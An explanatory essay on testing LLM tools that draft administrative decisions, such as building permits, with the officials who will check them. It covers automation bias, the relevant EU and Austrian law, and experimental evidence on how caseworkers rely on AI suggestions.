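# Testing LLM decision support with the officials who will use it: user studies before deployment in public administration

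## The draft decision, automation bias and the demand for a user study

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text using patterns from very large collections of writing. Public authorities have started to use them for decision support, which means informing or drafting a decision that a human official remains responsible for. Some uses are modest, such as summarising a long file. A more ambitious use is the draft decision, a complete decision with reasons that the LLM writes for an official to check, change or reject. In a user study before deployment, officials use such a tool on test cases, and researchers measure how well they decide with its help.

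The running example is a building authority that wants an LLM to draft its permit decisions. It comes from the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch, who has also made the most specific case for user studies before deployment.

### A building permit in four steps

Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describes a simple version of the process:

1. The applicant files the application and all required documents electronically, in a standardised format.
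2. The authority feeds the information into the decision-support system.
3. The LLM drafts a complete decision with an explanation, and the system passes this draft to the responsible official.
4. The official checks the draft and issues it as it stands, or with slight changes, or issues a completely different decision.

In the drafting step, the LLM can write freely, in which case its text also determines whether the applicant gets the permit. Alternatively, another component, such as a set of coded rules, can determine the outcome, and the LLM only writes it up. The two designs may look the same on the official's screen, but the mistakes to look for are different.

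An official who writes a decision from scratch, or assembles it from standard text blocks, has to work through the file first. An official who is given a draft to check receives the conclusion and the reasons before opening the site plan. Pesch expects this to save a lot of time, since officials would spend less of it extracting the relevant facts from complex files. That is plausible, but some of the time saved is time in which an official would have noticed that the form and the site plan don't match.

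A draft also differs from a risk score or a bare recommendation to grant or refuse. With a score, the official still has to write the reasons and usually cannot see where the number came from. In a draft, every factual and legal claim is written out, so the official can compare each one with the file and the statute. Pesch argues on this basis that an official who has properly checked the draft can adopt its reasons, and that neither the applicant nor a court then needs to know how the model works.

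The reasons in a draft decision do not record how the LLM reached its output. Pesch gives the example of a lawful refusal that the LLM in fact produced because of the applicant's address, after training on old files in which the authority had turned down people from the same street. The official's check is what makes the reasons the authority's own, but a fluent, convincing draft tempts the official to skip it. Pesch concedes that it will be hard in practice to distinguish decisions that a human thought through from decisions that the LLM in effect made alone. An official who spent an hour on the file and one who spent ten seconds can sign the same text, so nobody can tell from the archive of signed permits whether officials are checking the drafts.

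### How checking fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to stop looking further, when available information shows the output is wrong. Researchers usually divide the resulting errors into two types, and a single permit file can illustrate both.

Suppose local rules require a setback of at least three metres between a house and the plot boundary. The site plan shows 2.4 metres, but the LLM misreads this as 3.4 and drafts a permit. An official who signs it makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output. Now suppose the LLM reads the setback correctly, but the house lacks a required second escape route and the draft doesn't mention it. An official who sees no warning and never opens the floor plans makes an omission error, missing a problem because the tool did not point it out. Omissions may well be the worse problem with draft decisions, because the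 official can check a wrong figure against the file, while a missing paragraph gives them nothing to compare.

Over-reliance means accepting outputs that the official should have rejected, like the permit with the misread setback. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) uses the word in much the same way, for failing to correct erroneous AI recommendations. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring outputs that the official should have accepted. For example, an official who caught the tool in a mistake last week might refuse a permit even though the house does stand 3.4 metres from the boundary and the draft is correct. The applicant then loses a permit they are legally entitled to. In a study that counted only missed errors, officials who rejected every output would score best.

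Over-reliance and automation bias are easily confused. An official who would have misread the same blurred figure without any tool has still accepted a wrong draft, but the tool did not cause the mistake. Gadala (2017), in *Automation Bias*, a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, defines automation bias as decision errors that the tool makes more likely, or that people do not make without it. This definition is broader than the usual one and includes errors that are neither commissions nor omissions. For example, a user may overlook a problem that the tool flagged because it flags so much else. Whichever definition researchers adopt, they need an unaided baseline that measures how well the same kind of officials decide the same kind of cases without the tool.

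There is good evidence that automation bias exists. Gadala describes work by Alberdi and colleagues in which some clinicians using computer-aided detection to read breast X-rays missed cancers that they had caught without it. In a flight-monitoring task that Mosier and colleagues ran in the 1990s, pilots with an automated aid made more errors than pilots working manually. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which erroneous clinical decision support raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%. None of these people were checking a legal text, so the figures can't be used to predict the size of the effect in a building authority.

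### The demand

Pesch's conclusion is that authorities should deploy an LLM-based decision-support system only after thorough testing and empirical validation to ensure human oversight. Human oversight here means an official's real ability and practice of checking, changing and refusing what the tool produces, which EU law requires in many such cases. The validation has to include user studies, and Pesch specifies them in three respects:

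- They use the specific system.
- They fit the specific use case, for which her example is decisions to grant or deny building permits.
- They involve members of the particular group of officials who are to use the system.

The "specific system" has to mean the exact combination of model version, instructions, document search, interface and workflow that the authority will deploy. The people in the study have to come from the particular group of officials who will use it. The demand therefore rules out a good deal of convenient evidence, such as a vendor's trial of the same model with a different interface, a trial on parking fines, or one in which law students stand in for permit officers.

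Pesch's reason is that personal factors, contextual factors and tool characteristics can all affect automation bias. Pesch cites the literature review in Gadala's thesis, which sorts the factors into four groups.

| Gadala's group | Factors | In a building authority |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Cognitive factors, personality traits, experience, individual characteristics, functional state | A new permit officer, or a tired one |
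| Tool | Reliability, level of automation, interface properties | A full draft, or only a list of open points |
| Environmental | Contextual factors, task-related factors, training, policies, sequence of advice | A backlog, or a rule to read the file before the draft |
| Attitudinal | Bias towards automation, trust and self-confidence | An officer who assumes that the software knows the code |

Pesch's three headings condense Gadala's groups. "Contextual" is only one item in Gadala's environmental group, alongside training and office policy, and Pesch's sentence has no heading for the attitudinal group. The difference matters mainly to anyone using the list as a checklist, because an authority given only the word "context" might reproduce the time pressure of the office and forget the training course. Otherwise it matters little, since Gadala treats attitudes as closely related to personal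 factors and Pesch elsewhere wants social scientists to study users' attitudes to LLMs.

A second caution is that the list, as Gadala acknowledges, covers factors that affect automation use in general. Gadala used this broader scope because there was less research on automation bias in the narrow sense. For several factors, the studies disagree even about the direction of the effect.

Eigner and Händler arrived at a similar grouping in their literature review on LLMs, sorting the influences into technological, psychological and decision-specific ones (such as task difficulty and accountability). They found little research on the subject, and filled gaps with assumptions drawn from work on older decision-support systems and on human decision-making generally. Their agreement with Gadala is some reassurance that the list is sensible, but not independent proof that each factor matters when an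 official checks an LLM's draft.

### From border control to building permits

The three-part demand predates its application to LLMs. Pesch cites *Data Protection and Machine-Learning-Supported Decision-Making at the EU Border* (Pesch, Dimitrova and Boehm, 2022) for it, a paper on the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). ETIAS is meant to screen travellers who need no visa for the Schengen area. Software compares each application with EU databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system issues the travel authorisation automatically. If there is a match, an official in a national unit reviews the case and decides.

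Pesch and Boehm, in their chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), see the danger in that review, where officials may simply follow the match, particularly when they lack the information to question it. For a related tool that looks for travellers with multiple identities, they want eu-LISA, the EU agency that develops these systems, to run empirical studies and tests with real users. They suggest that the display of results, the wording, and a notice that the tool also flags honest travellers might each reduce automation bias. They also ask the agency to use tests with real users to design ETIAS so that it safeguards the official's review.

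There is still little experience with ETIAS itself. The 2022 paper described it as due to be running by the end of that year, but in April 2026 Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* still reported an unsettled timetable.

The demand for a user study began with a system that raises flags, and Pesch extended it to one that writes reasons. That step is reasonable, since a page of legal argument is, if anything, more persuasive than a flag. Her article is a legal analysis and reports no experiment. Its premise, that various factors *can* affect automation bias, supports the conclusion that an authority cannot assume a result from elsewhere will hold for its own staff, but it does not show that the bias will be large in any given office.

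Recent work supports that more modest claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public switched their answers in response to decision support more often than cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it used domain experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. Testing the real officials may therefore show less automation bias than testing stand-ins. A trial with stand-ins could lead an authority to give up a tool that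 its own staff would have handled well.

### Why a benchmark score for the model is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and an authority can run one on an LLM without involving any officials. The result is useful because a model that gets half the permits wrong is not worth a user study. But the benchmark measures only the LLM's draft, and the applicant receives the decision an official makes after seeing that draft.

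A little arithmetic shows the gap. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong drafts that officials catch and put right, and *u* the share of correct drafts that they spoil. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*u*.

The benchmark estimates only *e*, the share of drafts that are wrong. A model with a lower *e* can still lead to more wrong permit decisions if officials catch a smaller share of its errors. Two invented systems illustrate this, assuming for simplicity that officials never turn a correct draft into a wrong decision. With the weaker model, 10% of drafts are wrong, but officials are wary and catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of final decisions are wrong. With the stronger model, only 4% of drafts are wrong, but officials have come to trust it and catch 25% of the errors, so 3% of final decisions are wrong.

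The numbers are made up, but there is evidence for the mechanism. Gadala cites several studies in which people handled the tool's mistakes worst when the tool was otherwise highly reliable, and notes that users and a less reliable tool can sometimes perform better together because the users stay alert. Whether this effect is strong enough to cancel the gain from a better model depends on the case, and nobody can tell from the benchmark, because *d* may change when *e* does.

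Much of Pesch's article concerns the weak reasoning of the models available in 2023 and 2024, and those parts are now dated. Pesch cites research that found limited reasoning and poor planning, and notes that chatbots could give contradictory answers to the same prompt. She also warns that authorities could learn little about later, specialised models from findings on existing ones, and considers it premature to rule out LLMs for legal work.

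Pesch's argument about users requires only that the drafts are sometimes wrong and that officials may not notice. She worried more about highly capable models, because an official has little reason to open the file when the draft is nearly always right. Even a perfect score would not show whether a person had examined the case.

This does not fit well with Pesch's discussion of errors, which supposes that officials would likely be able to find and correct all of them. Perhaps they could, given time and a reason to look, but a user study measures whether they do so when they have thirty files waiting.

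To measure it, experts first fix a reference decision for each test case, which is the correct answer or, where the law leaves the authority discretion, the set of lawful answers. Researchers then insert an error, such as the 3.4-metre setback, into some of the drafts. The share of these errors that officials catch estimates *d*, and their handling of the sound drafts estimates *u*. A comparison with the unaided baseline shows whether the authority would decide better with the tool. If so, it can move on to a pilot, which is limited use of the tool on live cases before general deployment.

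## What the law requires before use, and the case for and against a mandatory study

No provision of EU law requires a building authority to run the kind of study Pesch asks for. Several provisions do require that an official really decides, but the law prescribes no method of proving that an authority meets this standard. A user study is the most direct way to find out whether it does. Building permits also probably fall outside the strictest part of the EU's AI Act, which contains the most detailed rules on human oversight.

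### When a signature counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects, such as the refusal of a building permit, that are based solely on automated processing. Article 22 does not apply if a human decides, so the authority needs to know what counts as a human deciding.

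Pesch relies on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, which require human involvement to be meaningful and not just formal. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 still applies if an officer routinely signs whatever the system produces.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her, and SCHUFA replied that it only informs its customers, who make the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always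 led banks to refuse a loan.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an organisation can follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. On their reading of *SCHUFA*, this is possible even when the person responsible has full power to decide otherwise.

The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used, and the Court might treat a draft produced and used within a single authority differently. If the Court treated both the same way, the authority would have to show how heavily its officials rely on the drafts. Signed permits are poor evidence of this because careful and careless officials would both sign a correct draft. Their behavior differs only when a draft is wrong. Wrong drafts may be rare in live work, but researchers can include them in a study on purpose.

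Article 22 of the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a construction company applying in its own name can't invoke it. It also permits fully automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where the person consents, or where national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Article 35 separately requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing begins, but an authority can complete one without observing officials using the tool.

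### Reasons that an official has adopted

Administrative law also requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. Pesch finds this duty in section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act and, at EU level, in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Reasons allow the applicant to challenge a decision and a court to review it. Having to write them also pushes the official to assess the case carefully.

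Pesch argues that an LLM's draft cannot fulfil the duty to give reasons if nobody checked it, however sound it reads, because it does not disclose what determined the outcome. The official can adopt the draft's reasons only after a proper check. Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck, two legal scholars whom Pesch cites, write about machine-learning systems in general and argue that the authority must also disclose how the system weighed the different factors. Pesch replies that after a proper check, how the LLM works explains only why the decision was made faster.

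That reply is convincing, but it makes legal compliance depend entirely on a check that cannot be seen in the text. The duty to give reasons is therefore a strong argument for a user study, though it does not require one.

It is also weaker where a mistake favours the applicant. Under section 39 of the German act, an authority need not give reasons when it grants an application and the decision does not interfere with anyone else's rights. A permit that ignores the three-metre setback may well affect the neighbour, but a permit for a house without its second escape route may affect nobody who has a right to object, and the applicant is unlikely to complain.

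Where the law gives an official discretion, following the draft every time may be unlawful for another reason. According to *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, officials may unlawfully tie their discretion to an in-house algorithm or improperly delegate it to an outside developer. Automation bias makes both more likely. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* also considers how administrative law could regulate the bias, but notes that the courts have not yet applied the relevant principles.

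### The AI Act probably does not reach building permits

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The closest entry for a building authority concerns essential public assistance benefits and services, such as healthcare and social support. A tool that decides on housing benefit would therefore be high-risk, but a tool that drafts building permits most likely would not, because a permit is not a form of assistance.

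The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The high-risk rules are still worth reading for authorities with other tasks, and a building authority could follow them voluntarily. They divide the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. An authority that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

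| Article | Who acts | What the Act requires or allows | Trial with the intended users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks, and test the system before use against metrics set in advance | Not expressly |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Not expressly |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use | No |
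| 27 | Mainly public bodies, as deployers | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use, including how human oversight will work | No, a description is enough |
| 60 | Provider or prospective provider | May test an Annex III system in real-world conditions, under an approved plan | No, Article 60 gives permission and imposes no duty |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a user study. The provider has to consider the likely context of use and the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer. One could argue that nobody can test a drafting tool "for its intended purpose" without the officials who check its drafts. But a provider could also argue that benchmarking the model is enough, and Article 9 does not clearly rule that out. Article 60 matters mostly for pilots, since it covers testing outside a laboratory or simulation. A study on closed or invented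 case files doesn't need approval under that article.

Article 14 names automation bias, and to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. But on this point it only requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. It does not require over-reliance to fall, set a tolerable level of it or require anyone to measure it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. In a permit office, that could mean a line on the screen warning officers not to trust the draft too much.

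They consider this reading wrong. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and they think that requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the awareness measures worked. This is probably the best argument that the Act already implies some form of testing, but it is two scholars' interpretation and the Act doesn't spell it out.

Article 14 also addresses only the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, while the deploying authority controls other major causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and the choice of staff. Article 26 requires deployers to use competent and well-supported people but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. A study with the real officials would test the provider's design and the office's working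 conditions together, since both the design and the backlog contribute when an official misses a setback on the screen.

Automation bias would be hard to prove after deployment. One bad permit is rarely enough evidence, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the LLM. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at training materials or the time stamps of decisions. A study before deployment would produce much better evidence while the authority could still act on it.

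They describe empirical testing of each oversight scheme as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to prescribe it for every high-risk system. They propose, more modestly, that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. A checklist takes little effort and would catch obvious failings, but it would not show whether a building authority's own officers notice a wrong setback.

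### How adding a human can remove a safeguard

Lighter rules for decisions that involve a human make sense if the human is a reliable safeguard. In a 2024 article on automation bias in public administration, Ruschemeier and Hondrich, a lawyer and a psychologist, dispute that reliability. They argue that legal systems count on human decisions for fairness and quality, and that human decisions fail to serve these functions when automation bias affects them. Relying on a tool can even make decisions worse than they would have been without it.

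*The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (Ruschemeier, 2023) observes that decision-support tools are in wide use, so a weakness in them affects many people, and that the risk of bias grows where staff make large numbers of similar decisions. Permit offices fit that description fairly well, at least when they handle applications for garages and loft conversions.

Ruschemeier and Hondrich's 2024 article proposes four steps against the bias in institutional settings. Their earlier workshop paper, *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023), mentions assessing systems before use, different levels of review, rotating staff, rights for the people affected and easier rules of evidence as possible legal tools. They also want verifiability as a minimum requirement, so the system, the user and the working conditions must all make checking possible. They argue that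 the weakest of the three limits how well anything can be checked, so a clear draft with links to every document does not help an officer who has four minutes per file. If they are right, an authority can't ensure verifiability by certifying only the software.

Austria's pending reform shows what the legal split can lead to. Current Austrian law requires a human to approve each administrative decision. The government bill of June 2026, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, would add a section 18a to the general code of administrative procedure and allow fully automated written decisions. The responsible top authority would choose the suitable matters by regulation. The bill sets four minimum conditions:

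- The system must be sufficiently traceable in technical terms.
- A competent or superior authority must carry out and document a test phase before use.
- The authority must be able to intervene in the process.
- Ongoing checks must ensure that the decisions are lawful and that the authority can correct them.

A person can cancel an automated decision by objecting within two weeks, and the authority may not automate the decision that replaces it. The authority can also revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months.

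The government justifies the reform mainly on grounds of efficiency. Its explanatory notes (Austrian Parliament, *Erläuterungen*) present the reform as a step towards a modern, citizen-friendly administration and say that automated systems can make procedures substantially more efficient. The impact assessment that Parliament published with the bill says there is considerable potential for savings but gives no valid estimate of their size, because nobody knows how many authorities will use the new powers.

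The digital-rights group epicenter.works objects that the bill leaves the choice of matters to regulations and does not exclude sensitive fields such as asylum or social assistance. Austria's roughly 2,092 municipalities run their own local affairs, so a municipal council could make that choice. Austrian courts have long required an authority to have a decisive influence on automated decisions, and the group doubts that the four conditions establish such influence when an LLM is used. It cites a UK asylum refusal that relied on a policy document. A tribunal judge found in July 2026 that the document appears never to have existed. If a caseworker signed the refusal letter, however, the case is at least as much evidence of the danger of careless checking as of the danger of full automation.

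Other critics accept parts of the reform. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, welcomes digitalisation but warns of a creeping transfer of decisions to computer programs without human control. The anti-discrimination association Klagsverband (2026) points out that a system can discriminate through characteristics that correlate with protected ones, as in Pesch's example of the applicant's address. In early September 2026 the bill was before parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee. epicenter.works sent the committee an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), and expected the debate to run through autumn and winter.

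The right to object protects people better than the critics allow, at least those who receive a wrong refusal and notice in time. It does much less about wrongly granted permits. Oddly, the bill's test phase applies only to *fully automated* decisions. A municipality that has an officer sign every LLM draft falls outside section 18a and does not have to run a test phase under it, even if the officer never opens a file. Where the test phase does apply, no official signs the decision, so there is no official's behaviour to test.

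Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. This permission is narrower than Austria's, and the section does not require authorities to test how officials handle drafts.

In the US, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. An AI-written draft can be a principal basis for a decision even if a human signs it, so the split between automated and human decisions matters less. Before deployment, agencies must test such AI in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. They must also assess its impact, train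 its operators and monitor it in use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

Of these rules, the memorandum comes closest to a general testing duty for decision support, but it doesn't require a trial with the intended users, and an agency could plausibly comply by testing only the model's outputs. It also doesn't bind the cities and counties that issue most American building permits.

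### Green's burden of proof

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) makes the most developed argument for requiring authorities to prove that oversight works. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents on two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool in the United States. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that humans keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human input.

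Green objects that all three approaches assume people can do the job, while the vast majority of research he reviews suggests they cannot do it reliably. Worse, he argues, the requirement makes flawed tools acceptable, because having a human present reassures the public and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to frontline staff. In the building authority, the officer who signed the 2.4-metre permit would be held responsible for it instead of the people who bought the system and set the quota of files.

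Green therefore wants to move the responsibility from the individual official to the institution, in two stages. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency would not use the algorithm. Second, the agency would publish the justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

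Green's reading of the research may be too pessimistic for the permit office. The article predates the current generation of LLMs, and many of its examples are risk scores, which give an official far less to check than a written draft does. Some studies of experts working in their own field have also found no automation bias. But his proposal only requires that oversight sometimes fails and that nobody can tell from the outside where. It then makes sense for the party that wants to introduce the tool to carry the burden of proof, since it has access to the officials and the files.

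Green and Pesch have slightly different requirements. An agency might satisfy Green with good studies from comparable offices, but Pesch insists on testing the specific system with the specific group of officials who will use it. Green would stop some projects that pass a user study, because he also asks whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all.

### Cost, small offices, changing models and human error

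The obvious objections to a mandatory study are the delay and the staff time it requires. Suppose an authority handles 2,000 applications a year and the tool saves half an hour on each, or 1,000 hours a year. A study takes 20 officials an eight-hour day, and experts spend another 200 hours preparing the cases, for a total of 360 hours. If the study also delays deployment by three months, the authority loses a further 250 hours of savings. The combined 610 hours equal a little over seven months of savings, which is tolerable for a tool that will run for years. This calculation leaves out the cost of unlawful permits, which can be large if a house has already been built.

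On the same figures, a village with 40 applications a year would save 20 hours a year with the tool and take 18 years to recover the 360 hours spent on the study alone. It may not even employ 20 people. If every authority had to run its own study, such villages would in practice either be kept from using LLMs or run worthless studies of two officers.

The reasonable answer is for several small authorities to test the same product together, with officers from each taking part. Sharing has legal precedents in Austria's bill, which allows a superior authority to carry out the test phase, and in Article 27 of the AI Act, which lets a deployer rely on an earlier impact assessment in similar cases. A joint study meets Pesch's demand to test with the particular group of officials less fully, since an officer working alone in a village differs from a team in a city. But combined with a short local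 check, it still provides far better evidence than a vendor's brochure.

The speed of model development is a more serious problem. If a study takes six months and the supplier replaces the model after three, the result describes a system that nobody uses any more. An authority can reduce the problem with a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes, though it then goes without improvements for a while. It can also keep the test cases and use them in a shorter study when an important update arrives. The objection counts against a slow approval procedure in which every change waits for a public hearing, and Green's second stage could become one. It is a weaker objection to testing itself, because if the model changes every three months, nobody knows how the current version affects officials.

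Another objection to a mandatory study is that officials also make mistakes without an LLM. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) contrasts significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including public administration, with a legal impulse to insist on a human in the loop. If an LLM would improve permit decisions, applicants get worse decisions for every month that testing delays its use, and requiring it to perform perfectly in the study would prolong that delay.

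Comparing officials' decisions with and without the tool answers much of this objection, because a tool that lets some errors through can still pass if officials decide better with it. Delaying a good tool does harm, but since nobody knows before the study whether the tool is good, that harm is a stronger argument for a quick study than for no study.

Lobel's point becomes more difficult for an authority if officials add more errors than they correct. If a model gets 2% of drafts wrong, and officials catch 30% of those errors but spoil 3% of the correct drafts, the formula from the first section gives a final error rate of about 4.3%, more than twice that of the LLM alone. These numbers are again invented, but such a result is possible. The law would then still require a human to decide, even though the study had shown that the human made the decisions less accurate.

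Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that humans keep making the decisions. A legislature can defend that choice, but an applicant who is wrongly denied a permit because of it can reasonably ask how often such errors happen. Better training or a different interface might also prevent these errors, but the authority could find out only by testing them.

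Authorities should monitor these systems after deployment, but monitoring does not replace a study beforehand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls for rigorous monitoring of automated decision-making that significantly affects people's lives. However, a monitor who sees only signed permits does not know which drafts were wrong. To find out, experts would have to decide a sample of the files again, which is much of the work of a study, and applicants would already have their permits.

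## Specifying the system to be tested, and how its features affect reliance

Before the user study starts, the authority writes down exactly what it is going to test, and then stops changing it. For the permit tool, the specification would have to include:

- the exact model version and its settings, since one product name can cover several models in a year
- the instructions that the model receives with every file, word for word
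- the document search, meaning which statutes, local plans and old decisions the system can look up, and how many passages it hands to the model
- the screen, including how many clicks it takes to accept a draft and how many to reject one
- the point in the workflow at which the official first sees the draft

Detailed specification matters because small technical choices can change what a model does. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a simulation testing whether an arbitrary first number pulls an LLM's estimates towards it, as it does with people. Combining nine models, three kinds of instructions and a handful of other reasonable choices gives 2,430 versions of the experiment, and researchers who picked different versions could reach different conclusions.

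The effect of one part of a system can also depend on another. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, added a document search to five models and tested them on dermatology questions. GPT-5 gained 0.3 percentage points from the search, while the weaker Gemma 3 gained 8.6. On recent case reports that none of the models could have seen in training, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and Gemma 3 gained 22.7. An authority that has tested one model with its document search therefore can't assume the result will hold if it switches to another model.

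Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout in the physician part of their study, partly because a clinic can run it on its own machines and keep the version fixed. An authority that rents its model over the internet depends on the contract to keep the version from changing.

Until the system is frozen at the end of development, the developers can try out screens with two or three officials and change whatever doesn't work. If the authority still can't choose between two designs, it has two systems to test and needs enough officials for both.

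### Accuracy without the officials

The authority then runs the frozen system on cases of the kind it handles and compares the drafts with the reference decisions. This gives *e*, the share of drafts that are wrong. A published score for the model or a multiple-choice version of the task is a poor substitute. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested a chatbot from the US company Nava that helps caseworkers advise people on food assistance. It got 85% of the questions right in multiple-choice form, but only 76% when it had to write out the answers, which is much closer to drafting a permit.

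The test set also has to include files on which the document search does badly. Chanda and colleagues compared their models only on the 45% of exam questions for which the search software rated its own results as sufficient. That is a fair way to compare models, but officials in a permit office would also receive drafts based on search results rated insufficient.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds of errors the drafts contain. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts graded AI-written documents for drug regulators on seven dimensions. They found no critical regulatory errors, but some drafts gave an onset of 11 hours instead of 7 or claimed a link between dose and response where none existed. Others left out too much about methods and results to be submitted. A building authority could count wrong outcomes, wrong facts, wrong rules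 and missing issues separately, because officials will probably catch some of these more reliably than others.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated check to count errors in 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts that staff used averaged 0.27 errors, against 0.69 in the drafts they discarded, so staff were evidently filtering out worse drafts. But a few subtle omissions, such as failing to tell the patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 used drafts, so this is only a hint that staff miss such omissions.

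### What caseworkers did with good and bad suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which people used LLM output on questions from their own work. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers, with about four years of experience on average, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help clients apply for food assistance under SNAP, a federal programme called CalFresh in California.

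Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about fictional clients, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions came from a set of 770 that GPT-4 had drafted, mostly based on errors that federal audits of the programme find. Auditors revised the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer.

Thirty-one caseworkers worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the accuracy of these suggestions across ten levels, from 53% (21 of 45 wrong) to 100%.

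The caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. The average was 8 points higher with the worst chatbots (53–73% accurate), 24 points higher with the middle group (80–93%), and 27 points higher with the best (96–100%), so the best added only three points over the middle group. Once chatbot accuracy reached about 80%, caseworkers did worse than if they had copied every suggestion, and above 90% the gap was wide. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions still got only 65% right.

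For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion, so they could see what each did to the share of correct answers:

| Question difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

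In the paper's text, the loss from an incorrect suggestion is about two-thirds on easy questions and 18 points overall. The plotted values, which the table uses, are 60% and 19.5 points. The difference doesn't matter much, but the plotted values are better for calculations.

Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, and incorrect ones did the most harm on easy questions, which most people would have answered correctly on their own. On these numbers, a chatbot has to be right on roughly four easy questions in five to leave users no less accurate than they would be without it. The row for easy questions is probably the most relevant to a building authority. The caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes and only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material, whereas a permit officer works with the same code every day and would find most files easy in this sense. That row is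 also the weakest evidence, since it rests on four questions.

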